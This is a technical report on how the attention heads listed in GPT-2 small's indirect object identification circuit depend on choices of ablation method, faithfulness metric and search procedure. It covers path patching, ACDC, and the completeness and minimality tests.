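# How the list of attention heads in GPT-2 small's indirect object identification circuit changes with ablation method, metric and search algorithm

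## The task, the model and what it means to list a circuit's components

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence about two people with the name that has appeared only once. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". On sentences like this, GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 language models OpenAI released in 2019, nearly always gives the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one. Explaining how it does this has become a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to trace a neural network's behaviour to particular computations inside it.

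The published circuit, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), is a list of 26 attention heads sorted into seven classes by function. An attention head is a small unit that moves information from one word to another, and GPT-2 small has 144 of them. Other researchers have since re-tested the list or derived their own, some with automated searches, and they have not always found the same heads. This section describes the prompts, the parts of the model, and the decisions that turn measurements into a list, which help explain how lists for the same model and task can differ.

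### The prompts

GPT-2 small processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Mary and John sentence has fourteen of them, one for each word and one for the comma. Four matter for the task:

| Label | Token in the example | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| IO | "Mary" | the indirect object, and the right answer |
| S1 | the first "John" | the first mention of the subject |
| S2 | the second "John" | the second mention of the subject |
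| END | the final "to" | the last token, where the model makes its prediction |

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Every filler word is one token long, so that each position holds the same kind of word in every prompt built from the same template.

Each template comes in two name orders, labeled with A for the indirect object and B for the subject. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to Mary" is ABBA, and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to Mary" is BABA. The last letter in each label stands for the answer. With both orders, a model can't solve the task by always repeating the first name, which would be right for every ABBA prompt but wrong for every BABA prompt.

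The experiments also need prompts with the same grammar but no right answer. Wang and colleagues made these by filling the templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Because no name repeats, nothing indicates which of the first two people to name next. The papers call these prompts the ABC distribution, but we will call them three-name prompts.

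### The parts of GPT-2 small

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes the smallest GPT-2 as having 12 layers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 117 million parameters. The Hugging Face model card gives 124 million parameters. Each layer has 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feed-forward network. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.9 is the tenth head in the tenth layer.

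All of these parts communicate through the residual stream, a vector of 768 numbers that the model keeps at each token position. The vector starts out as an encoding of the token and its position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out that every layer takes its input from this stream and adds its output back in, so the stream is a running sum of everything computed so far. A head in layer 2 can affect a head in layer 9 directly, because its output is still in the sum when layer 9 reads it.

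An MLP works on each token position separately. Only the attention heads carry information between positions, which IOI obviously requires, since the names sit early in the sentence and the prediction happens at its end. At each position, a head compares a query vector with a key vector from every position up to that one, and converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then takes a weighted sum of value vectors from those positions and adds the result to the stream. In symbols, the output of a head at position $i$ is

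$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices learned in training. The weights $A_{ij}$ settle where the head takes information from, and the two matrices settle what it copies.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at END into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities.

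### How well the model does the task

*Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, works through one prompt of this kind, in which John hands over a bottle of milk and the right answer is "Mary". GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70%. It gives "John" a logit of 15.35 and a probability of 4.5%, about the same as "the" and "them".

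The usual score for the task is the logit difference, the logit of the IO name minus the logit of the S name. Here it is 18.09 − 15.35 = 2.74, which makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable as "John". The TransformerLens tutorial gives two reasons for preferring this score to a plain probability. First, adding the same constant to every logit changes no prediction, and the subtraction cancels any such constant. Second, the score isolates the choice between the two names from other things the model has to get right, such as whether the sentence calls for a name at all. However, the score doesn't cancel a general preference for one name, and the model leans towards "John" over "Mary". To correct for this, the tutorial runs every sentence twice, once with each name as the answer.

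Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the IO name and the S name. GPT-2 small gave the IO name the higher logit in 99.3% of the prompts, but the mean probability of the IO name was only 49%, so about half of the probability went to other tokens. A study that scores how well the model chooses between the two names therefore does not fully measure how strongly it predicts that either name comes next.

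### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

To define a circuit, researchers first represent the model as a graph. Each node is a whole component, such as head 9.9 or the MLP of layer 0. Each edge connects one component's output to an input of a later component, for example from a head in layer 7 to the query of head 9.9. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts 158 nodes in GPT-2 small: 144 heads, 12 MLPs, the token input and the logits. There are roughly 32,000 edges, because every component feeds every later one and each head has three separate inputs (query, key and value). Head 9.9 alone has 354 incoming edges, three from each of the 118 earlier nodes.

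A circuit is a subgraph that is responsible for some behaviour. The published circuit has 26 of the 144 heads as its nodes. In this report, a component list is the set of heads, and in some studies MLPs, that a method keeps as the circuit.

Researchers test whether components are "responsible" by ablating them, which means running the model as usual but replacing the output of one or more components with a value meant to remove its information about the prompt. For instance, they can replace a head's output at END with its average output over many three-name prompts. According to Wang and colleagues, this kind of replacement removes whatever varies across the prompts, such as which name the head is passing on, and keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it is passing on a name. Other possible replacements include zeros and the output from a different prompt.

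Ablation supports two tests. A researcher can ablate one component and leave the rest of the model intact, to see whether the behaviour suffers, or ablate everything outside a proposed circuit, to see whether the behaviour survives. The second test measures faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone matches the full model's score on the chosen metric. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness as the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$, where $F(M)$ is the full model's mean logit difference and $F(C)$ is the circuit's. For the published circuit the gap is 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

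That 87% belongs to one particular score. If a circuit lowered the logits of both names by the same amount, its logit difference would not change, although the model might now predict "the". Khadka uses a stricter measure based on KL divergence, which compares the full next-token distributions of the two runs:

$$f = 1 - \frac{KL}{KL_{\text{cut}}}$$

Here $KL$ is the divergence between the full model and the circuit, and $KL_{\text{cut}}$ is the divergence with every edge cut. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an empty circuit. Both measures are called faithfulness, but a circuit's score on one does little to predict its score on the other.

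### The choices behind a component list

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) describes a workflow that most earlier circuit studies had followed. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, and decide how finely to divide the model. They then repeatedly ablate parts of the model and discard those the behaviour doesn't need. Breaking this workflow into six choices is useful for comparing lists of components.

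The first is the **prompts**, both those that elicit the behaviour and those that supply replacement values. The second is the **replacement value**. The third is the **unit** of ablation, which can be a whole head, a head at one token position, a single edge, or a longer path. The unit also determines what can appear on the list. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact while they searched for the circuit, so no MLP could make their list, and the heads on it are those that matter while the MLPs are running. When they knocked out every MLP except the first as a separate check, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name.

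The fourth choice is the **score**. With a score in hand, each unit gets a number. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines the effect of the edge from component $i$ to component $j$ as the score of the normal run minus the score with that edge overwritten. In the notation used above for faithfulness, that is

$$F(M) - F(M_{ij}),$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the model with the edge overwritten and $F$ can be any score, not only the logit difference.

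The fifth choice is the **search rule**, meaning the order in which units are tested and the state of the rest of the model during each test. The sixth is the **cut-off**, which determines which units stay in the circuit. If overwriting an edge lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.36, the effect is 0.20, so a cut-off of 0.15 keeps the edge and a cut-off of 0.25 drops it.

The last two choices are easiest to see in Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC starts with the complete graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces each edge's value with its value on a corrupted prompt (one that does not elicit the behaviour), and measures how much this increases the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the current graph. If the increase is less than a threshold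 τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge. Every later test runs on the remaining graph, so an edge's measured effect depends on what ACDC has already removed.

The 2026 survey summarises ACDC as pruning an edge when the absolute size of its effect is below τ, but the published algorithm uses the signed change. If removing an edge brings the predictions much closer to the full model's, the published algorithm removes it, while the survey's version would keep it.

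The two studies made different choices almost all the way down:

| Choice | Wang and colleagues | Conmy and colleagues (ACDC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | IOI prompts and three-name prompts | IOI prompts, each with a corrupted counterpart |
| Replacement value | output on a three-name prompt (search); mean over three-name prompts (evaluation) | output on the corrupted prompt |
| Unit | paths between heads (search); heads at set token positions (evaluation) | edges between heads and MLPs |
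| Score | logit difference | KL divergence |
| Search rule | backwards from the logits, by hand | backwards from the output, edge by edge |
| Cut-off | judgement about which effects are large | fixed threshold τ |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the ablation methods of seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same one.

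Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit is defined only once the ablation method, the metric and the prompts are fixed, so these choices can't be ranked by how accurately they recover one true circuit. Their evidence comes from a tiny transformer whose program is known exactly, because its makers compiled it from code instead of training it. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are an "x". The model uses only one piece of information from the edge between the input and its only working attention head, which is the position of each token. Position is the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt doesn't change the output, and the edge is left out of the circuit. Replacing the value with zeros removes the position information, so under that method the edge is included.

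Both answers are correct because they address different questions. Conmy and colleagues tested three search algorithms on this model using replacement values from other prompts, but compared the results with the circuit that zero ablation would give. None of the algorithms fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues compared the results of edge-level versions of the same algorithms with the circuit that matched their replacement values, and all three scored perfectly. For IOI, the equivalent question is whether working out that the next word should be a name counts as part of the task. Zero ablation includes that step in the circuit, while ablation with an average over prompts that all call for a name leaves it out.

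The search rule can change a list just as much, even with everything else held fixed. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical, parallel chains of components, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. Ablating any one component in the intact model has no effect, because the other chain still produces the behaviour, so a search that tests components one at a time would list none of them. ACDC would drop whichever chain it tested first, since the behaviour would survive, and then have to keep the other. To list both chains, a researcher has to remove one before measuring the other.

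## How the 2022 study chose its 26 heads

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the prediction. They first looked for heads that act directly on the logits, then for heads that those heads depend on, and continued until they reached heads that read the names. In each round they applied the same measurement, which they call path patching, to a different target. They added a head to the list if changing what it sent to the target clearly changed the logit difference.

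### Path patching

Ablating a head can show that it matters, but not how it affects the output. For example, head 7.3 can affect head 9.9 directly through the residual stream, or indirectly through a layer 8 head that reads from the stream and writes its own output back. Ablating 7.3 changes both routes, whereas path patching changes only the direct one.

To measure how much the query of 9.9 depends on 7.3, the procedure runs as follows:

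1. Run the model on an IOI prompt, and again on the same sentence with three random names in place of the original ones. Store the output of every head in both runs.
2. Run the IOI prompt again, holding every head at its stored IOI output except 7.3, which gets its output from the three-name run. Let the MLPs and layer norms (rescaling steps before each component reads the stream) compute as usual.
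3. Record the query that 9.9 would compute from this altered stream.
4. Run the IOI prompt one last time with no heads held fixed, but insert the recorded query into 9.9.
5. Compare the logit difference of this last run with that of the unaltered model, and average the change over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 prevents indirect effects through layer 8. Step 4 lets everything after 9.9 change as it normally would, so the final logit difference reflects the altered query's effect on the prediction. Because the three-name prompt has no repeated name, a large drop in the logit difference means that the route normally carries information the model needs to tell the two names apart.

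The MLPs keep running in step 2, so a "direct" path between two heads can pass through any MLP between them. If an MLP transforms the output of head 7.3 before head 9.9 reads it, the measurement includes that MLP's effect in the connection between the two heads and does not score the MLP separately.

### Tracing the route back from the answer

In the first round, Wang and colleagues targeted the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. They patched each head at END in turn, and only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally push the output towards the right name. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 normally push it away from that name, since patching either one raised the logit difference.

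The first three heads, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, attend strongly to the IO name, with an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers took the residual stream at a name token, multiplied it by each head's value and output matrices, and converted the result into logits. For each of the three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to. On a copy test with the sign flipped, they scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

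Wang and colleagues next traced the name movers' queries at END, which help determine where the name movers attend. They did not trace the keys or values. They reasoned that the values simply carry the names being copied, and that the keys at the IO position probably hold little information about the task because the IO name comes so early in the sentence. This seems plausible, but they did not measure it. A head that affects the name movers only through their keys could not have been included in the list.

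Patching head 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 or 8.10 through the name movers' queries lowered the logit difference. From END, these heads attend mainly to S2, with an average weight of 0.51. When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to IO. Wang and colleagues called them "S-inhibition heads" because they normally reduce the name movers' attention to the subject.

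A further experiment tested what the S-inhibition heads pass on. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts, and the logit difference changed from its baseline of 3.55 as follows:

| Prompt that supplied the outputs | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| new random names in the same positions | 2.45 |
| same repeated name, but IO and S1 trade places | −0.99 |
| IO and S trade roles, which reverses both signals | −3.16 |

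The S-inhibition heads therefore transmit both the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first mention, and the position matters more. But they hardly attend to S1, so some earlier head must copy information about S1's position to S2, where they can read it.

Wang and colleagues therefore next used path patching to look for heads that affect the S-inhibition heads' values at S2. They found four, which they split into two pairs by attention pattern. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, called duplicate-token heads, attend from S2 back to S1, the earlier copy of the same name. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to the token just after S1. This is the pattern of an induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

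Both pairs show the same attention patterns on repeated sequences of random tokens. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 are among the three heads in the model that attend most to the earlier copy of a token, and 5.5 and 6.9 are among the five with the strongest induction pattern. Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs that carried altered positions caused a drop at least 88% as large as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but not its position caused a drop less than 8% as large. This is fairly direct evidence that these heads supply the position signal, although Wang and colleagues did not work out how an induction head's output comes to indicate a position. They also say they lacked time for some checks on the weights.

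An induction head relies on information about which token came before each position, and it normally gets this from a previous-token head. Wang and colleagues therefore patched the keys of the induction heads at the token after S1, and found heads 2.2 and 4.11. On random text, these two heads also attend to the preceding token more consistently than any others in the model. Patching the induction heads' queries at S2 revealed nothing significant.

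Three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, have less clear attention patterns and appeared only when Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads' keys. Head 0.10 attends from S2 to S1 but also to the words in between, and it does not stand out on the random-token test for duplicates. Head 5.8 attends to the token after S1 with a weight below 0.1. Wang and colleagues called the three heads "fuzzy" versions of the duplicate-token and induction heads, and suggested that they amplify the position signal. Oddly, the same experiment showed that heads 0.1 and 3.0 raise the logit difference through the S-inhibition heads' values but lower it through their keys.

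The rounds so far account for 18 heads. The other eight are backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues added after ablating the three name movers and repeating the first round.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Route that revealed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | to the logits, raising the score |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | END | to the logits, lowering the score |
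| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | to the name movers' queries |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | to the S-inhibition heads' values (0.10: keys only) |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | to the S-inhibition heads' values (5.8 and 5.9: keys only) |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | token after S1 | to the induction heads' keys |
| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | END | to the logits, with the name movers ablated |

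In this account of the Mary and John sentence, the previous-token heads record at the first "went" that "John" came just before. At the second "John", the duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repetition and encode the position of the first "John". At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads read this information and reduce the name movers' attention to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction.

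### 26 heads or 28

Wang and colleagues count 26 heads in the preprint but 28 in the abstract on the website of ICLR, the conference that published the paper in 2023. Neither abstract names the heads, so the two can't be compared directly.

The list does not appear to have changed after the preprint. Two later papers cite the 2023 conference version for a circuit of 26 heads. Conmy and colleagues describe the circuit as 26 heads out of 144. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) lists all 26 in an appendix, attributes them to the conference version's main circuit diagram, and matches the preprint on 25. It has 11.0 where the preprint has 11.10. This is almost certainly a dropped digit, because the same appendix elsewhere calls 11.10 a negative name mover.

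The number 28 also appears in Wang and colleagues' abstract for a 2022 NeurIPS workshop, which is worded almost identically to the ICLR abstract. It was most likely an early count that stayed on the ICLR page after the list had shrunk to 26. It is unclear which two heads account for the difference.

### Finding heads and testing the list

Wang and colleagues tested the list with a different intervention from the one they used to build it. During the search, they replaced one head's output along one path with its output on a matched three-name prompt, leaving the rest of the model intact. For the tests, they mean-ablated everything outside the circuit at once, except the MLPs, using averages over prompts built from the same template. This changes a head's output on every path.

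The tests and the search can therefore give different results for the same head. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 help through one route and hurt through another, and ablating the whole head shows only the net effect. The tests also don't check the routes, so a circuit with the same 26 heads but different proposed connections between them would get exactly the same score. The 87% figure from the first section, which later studies re-tested with other units of ablation, is evidence for the set of heads but not for the claims about what each head sends to the next.

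### Why faithfulness could not settle the list

For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a circuit of 13 heads, half as many as in the published circuit. It has the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, the two previous-token heads, and heads 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9. It leaves out the backup and negative name movers and the three fuzzy heads.

The smaller circuit's mean logit difference was 0.1 away from the full model's 3.56, while the published circuit's was 0.46 away. Choosing between the two by faithfulness alone would therefore favor the smaller circuit.

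A small faithfulness gap is weak evidence that a circuit contains the right heads, because faithfulness compares two average logit differences, and some heads raise the average while others lower it. When Wang and colleagues removed only the two negative name movers from the published circuit, its logit difference rose to 4.07. When they also removed head 5.9, it fell to 3.33. A circuit that leaves out heads of both kinds, as the 13-head circuit does, can therefore score close to the full model's 3.56 because the errors cancel.

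Redundancy causes a second problem. In the earlier example of two identical chains, a list with only one of them would be perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues added a test called completeness to catch such cases. They remove some set of heads $K$ from both the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$, and ask whether the two still behave alike. The incompleteness score is

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|,$$

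where $F$ is the mean logit difference and $C \setminus K$ means the circuit without the heads in $K$. For a complete circuit, the score should be small for every possible $K$.

For example, if $K$ is the three name movers, removing it lowers the full model's logit difference by only about 5%, because other heads take over. The smaller circuit lacks these backup heads, so it can't recover in this way. When Wang and colleagues removed whole classes or random sets of heads, the full model kept much more of its performance than the smaller circuit did, while the published circuit had low incompleteness scores on the same tests. This difference was their main quantitative argument for the longer list.

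A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues also used a greedy search to find subsets whose removal was damaging. They started with no heads removed. At each step, they drew ten random heads from the circuit (five for the smaller circuit) and removed the one whose removal changed the circuit's score the most. They ran the search ten times and kept the sets with the highest incompleteness scores.

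The published circuit did badly here. Its incompleteness score reached 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference and only coincidentally the same percentage as for faithfulness. The smaller circuit had similarly large scores. The published circuit therefore does better on the completeness test when whole classes or random sets of heads are removed, but neither circuit accounts for everything the model does.

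The heads missing from the list are much harder to identify. Wang and colleagues print four of the sets that the search found, and each mixes heads from several classes. One consists of both previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11), an induction head (5.5) and a negative name mover (10.7). All four sets contain at least one previous-token head and at least one induction head. This might mean that the model has other ways of detecting the repeated name that the list doesn't include, but four sets chosen by a search are too few to establish it.

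### Does every head on the list matter?

The third test, minimality, looks for heads that don't belong. Removing one head from a circuit with backups may change very little even if the head does real work, so Wang and colleagues first removed a set $K$ of other heads from the circuit and then measured the effect of removing the head $v$ as well:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|.$$

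A head passes if this number is large for at least one choice of $K$. These are some of their results, with the change also expressed as a share of the full model's 3.56:

| Head removed | Heads removed beforehand | Logit difference before | After | Change | Share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | none | 2.62 | 2.26 | −0.36 | 10% |
| 10.0 | 9.9 | 2.26 | 1.91 | −0.35 | 10% |
| 9.6 | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | +0.20 | 6% |
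| 10.7 | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | +0.94 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 | −1.30 | 37% |
| 0.10 | 0.1, 3.0 | 1.66 | 0.60 | −1.06 | 30% |
| 3.0 | 0.1, 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.60 | −0.45 | 13% |
| 5.8 | 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 | 3.83 | −0.24 | 7% |
| 9.0 or 11.9 | all name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | −0.04 | 1% |

In the table's first row, nothing has been removed before 9.9, so 2.62 should be the score of the whole 26-head circuit. But a faithfulness gap of 0.46 implies a score of 3.10. Wang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. If 2.62 were the right figure, the circuit would recover 74% of the full model's logit difference instead of 87%. The table is still useful for comparing heads, but its entries shouldn't be combined with the faithfulness result.

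Head 9.6 passed because removing it after 9.9 and 10.0 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. The formula takes the absolute value of the change, so an increase counts as much as a decrease. The increase is surprising because 9.6 is a name mover, and in the first round of path patching it was one of the three heads that most clearly helped the right answer. The test shows that 9.6 affects this reduced circuit, but not that it helps. One possible explanation is that the remaining heads compensate more strongly when all three name movers are missing, which would fit what Wang and colleagues saw in the full model.

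A head's score also depends on which heads were removed first. The 0.24 for head 5.8 comes from a circuit without the two negative heads, while the entries for 5.5 and 6.9, which belong to the same class as 5.8, come from a circuit without the other induction heads. Wang and colleagues usually removed the rest of a head's class first, but made other choices where that gave an unconvincing result. The criterion allows this, since it requires only some $K$ that reveals the head's contribution. But this freedom makes the test easy to pass, and two entries with different sets $K$ can't be used to judge which head is more important.

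Minimality figures can be compared more fairly within a class. Wang and colleagues tested each of the three duplicate-token heads after removing the other two, and the fuzzy head 0.10 mattered more than 3.0. In the search, however, 3.0 showed up when they patched values, the route they considered most important, while 0.10 showed up only when they patched keys. The smaller circuit keeps 3.0 and drops 0.10, although someone going by the minimality figures alone would do the opposite.

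The weakest cases are heads 9.0 and 11.9. Each changed the logit difference by 0.04, or 1.1% of the full model's score, and only after all the name movers and negative heads had been removed. The paper describes every head's effect as nontrivial, meaning at least 1% of the original logit difference. A 2% threshold would have excluded both heads from the list, and the table has no margin of error to show whether 0.04 is distinguishable from zero.

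The same table also shows what happens to the circuit when an entire class is missing:

| Class removed from the circuit | Remaining logit difference |
|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads | 0.24 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.60 |
| Induction heads | 0.97 |
| Previous-token heads | 1.31 |
| Name movers | 2.11 |
| Negative name movers | 4.07 |

Removing the S-inhibition heads nearly eliminates the circuit's preference for the right name. Removing the three name movers leaves most of its logit difference of 2.62, although these heads have the strongest positive effect on the logits in the intact model. A ranking by direct effect would put the name movers first, but a ranking by the effect of removing each class would put them near the bottom, because the backup heads compensate for their absence.

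### Why no MLP is on the list

Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads because only heads move information between positions. They left the MLPs running during both the search and the tests, so every figure above measures the 26 heads together with all 12 MLPs.

They checked the MLPs separately, ablating each one and measuring its direct effect on the logits by path patching. Ablating the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model preferred the repeated name. By the standard applied to heads 9.0 and 11.9, the first MLP would easily qualify for the list. Ablating any other single MLP had relatively little effect.

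The first MLP can arguably be treated as background to the task. It comes before all but the first layer of heads, so almost everything later in the model receives tokens that it has already transformed. In their copy test for name movers, Wang and colleagues took each name from the residual stream after this MLP. Ablating it may therefore damage the model's representation of words in general, rather than a step specific to IOI. Wang and colleagues' experiments do not distinguish between these two possibilities.

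Leaving out the other 11 MLPs is harder to justify. Removing any one of them seems to do little harm, but removing all 11 together also makes the model prefer the wrong name, as the first section described. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern among the name movers, where the model still performed well without the obvious heads because other heads compensated. They searched for those replacements and added eight heads to the list, but left the question of the MLPs to future work.

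Nanda's *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, recorded with three members of the team, lists their suggestions for further research. One is to find out what the MLPs do in IOI, a problem described there as "quite broad and hard". Another is to study GPT-Neo, a model of the same size that, according to the list, performs the task through a chain of MLPs.

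## What replaces an ablated head's output

Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a single three-name prompt when searching for the circuit, and with its average output over many such prompts when testing it. Other researchers have used zeros, outputs from unrelated IOI prompts, or constants fitted by gradient descent. The damage from an ablation depends on both what the head was doing and what replaces its output, so the choice of replacement can affect which heads look important.

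In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) compared several of these choices on IOI and proposed the last one, optimal ablation.

### Five replacement values

Let $h(x)$ be the output of head $h$ on prompt $x$, and let $D$ be the set of prompts from which a study takes its replacement values. Each method puts one of these values in place of $h(x)$:

| Ablation | Value that replaces $h(x)$ |
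|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}[h(X')]$, the average output over $D$ |
| Resample | $h(X')$, where $X'$ is a prompt from $D$ chosen independently of $x$ |
| Counterfactual | $h(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is the same sentence with different names |
| Optimal | $a^*$, the constant that least disturbs the model's predictions |

The last of these is defined by

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\, KL\big(M(X) \parallel M_h(X, a)\big),$$

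where $M(X)$ is the full model's next-token distribution and $M_h(X, a)$ is the distribution when $a$ replaces the head's output.

**Zero ablation** removes a head's entire output, including any part that is the same on every prompt. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later components might rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset. Zeroing such a head can do a lot of damage even if the head carries no information about the prompt. When Li and Janson zero a head, they leave its output unchanged at the padding token that starts every prompt, because this output is always the same and heads may attend there when nothing else in the sentence is relevant to them.

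**Mean ablation** replaces a head's output with its average over $D$, which keeps what is constant across $D$ and removes what varies. The average would be the best single guess at the output if the rest of the model responded to that output linearly and the loss were squared error, but neither condition holds here. The average may be a vector that the head never produces, and later layers may respond badly to it.

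**Resample ablation** replaces a head's output with one the head really does produce, but on a different prompt. Later layers therefore receive wrong information instead of none.

**Counterfactual ablation** also uses a real output, from a prompt that matches the original token by token except for the names. Li and Janson call this a partial ablation because it preserves whatever the two prompts share, such as the wording, the place and the object. The other four methods in the table are total ablations, meaning that the replacement is statistically independent of the prompt.

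**Optimal ablation** gives every prompt in $D$ the same constant, which removes everything that distinguishes one prompt from another. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. When they ablate single components, they fit a separate constant for each token position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and one more for all later positions. For circuits, they fit one constant per component and use it at every position after the padding token. A head's constant has 64 numbers, which the head's own output matrix converts into the 768 of the residual stream, so the constant can only add vectors to the residual stream that the head could add itself.

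### One word for several interventions

These definitions do not specify $D$, and studies that use the same term choose it differently. Wang and colleagues computed the mean over three-name prompts built from the same template as the prompt under test. They chose three-name prompts because averaging over IOI prompts would preserve the information that one name is repeated, which is useful for the task. They averaged within a template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

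Li and Janson average a head's output over 20,000 IOI prompts from all templates, separately at each token position. The fifth token is "went" in the Mary and John sentence but "David" in a prompt that begins "Then, Charlie and David had a long argument", so their average for that position mixes outputs at verbs with outputs at names. They also test a "counterfactual mean" over three-name prompts, but they again average by position and not by template, so neither mean reproduces Wang and colleagues' method. By Li and Janson's definition, Wang and colleagues' version is a partial ablation, because the replacement depends on the prompt's template.

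The meaning of "resample" also varies. Li and Janson draw another IOI prompt from any template and cut or pad it if the lengths differ. Miller and colleagues use the word for outputs taken from three-name prompts, which is closer to what Li and Janson call counterfactual ablation.

Li and Janson's counterfactual prompts are slightly unclear. According to their main text, random distinct names replace the originals, and their conference slides give an example with the three different names Ash, Serena and Brock. But an example in their appendix changes Alice, Bob and Alice into Charlie, David and Charlie, which keeps the repetition. The appendix example is probably a slip, but the difference would matter for the list of heads. In the experiment on S-inhibition heads in the previous section, replacing the heads' outputs with those from prompts with new names in the same positions left 2.45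 of the 3.55 logit difference. A study that kept the repetition would therefore underestimate the importance of the heads that detect it and pass that information on.

The definitions imply the following about four kinds of information a head might carry. "Swapped" means the head passes on another prompt's information instead.

| Replacement | Which names appear | That a name repeats | Sentence structure | That a name should come next |
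|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | removed | removed | removed | removed |
| Mean over IOI prompts from all templates | removed | kept | blurred | kept |
| Mean over three-name prompts from the same template | removed | removed | kept | kept |
| Resample from IOI prompts | swapped | kept | usually swapped | kept |
| Counterfactual with three names | swapped | removed | kept | kept |
| Optimal constant fitted on IOI prompts | removed | can be kept | removed | can be kept |

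Suppose a head only signaled that some name had appeared twice, and did so in the same way on every IOI prompt. Wang and colleagues' mean would remove this signal, so the head could be included in the circuit, but Li and Janson's mean would preserve it, so the head would appear useless. The duplicate-token heads in the published circuit also indicate where the first mention was. That position differs between ABBA and BABA prompts, so even an average over IOI prompts disrupts this information.

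Zero ablation would detect a head that only made names in general more likely, but the other methods might not, as with the position information in Miller and colleagues' tiny transformer.

### Deleting information and inserting misleading information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can harm a prediction: deletion, which removes information the model would have used, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. The inserted value might make the model treat the prompt as a different prompt. It might also conflict with the outputs of the intact components, producing a combination that did not occur in training and that the model has not learned to handle.

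They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has only two possible inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. On $x$ it outputs the probabilities (1, 0), and on $x'$ it outputs (0, 1). Without the component's information, a sensible model would hedge and output (0.5, 0.5). The KL divergence from the original prediction would then be

$$1 \cdot \log \frac{1}{0.5} = \log 2 \approx 0.69.$$

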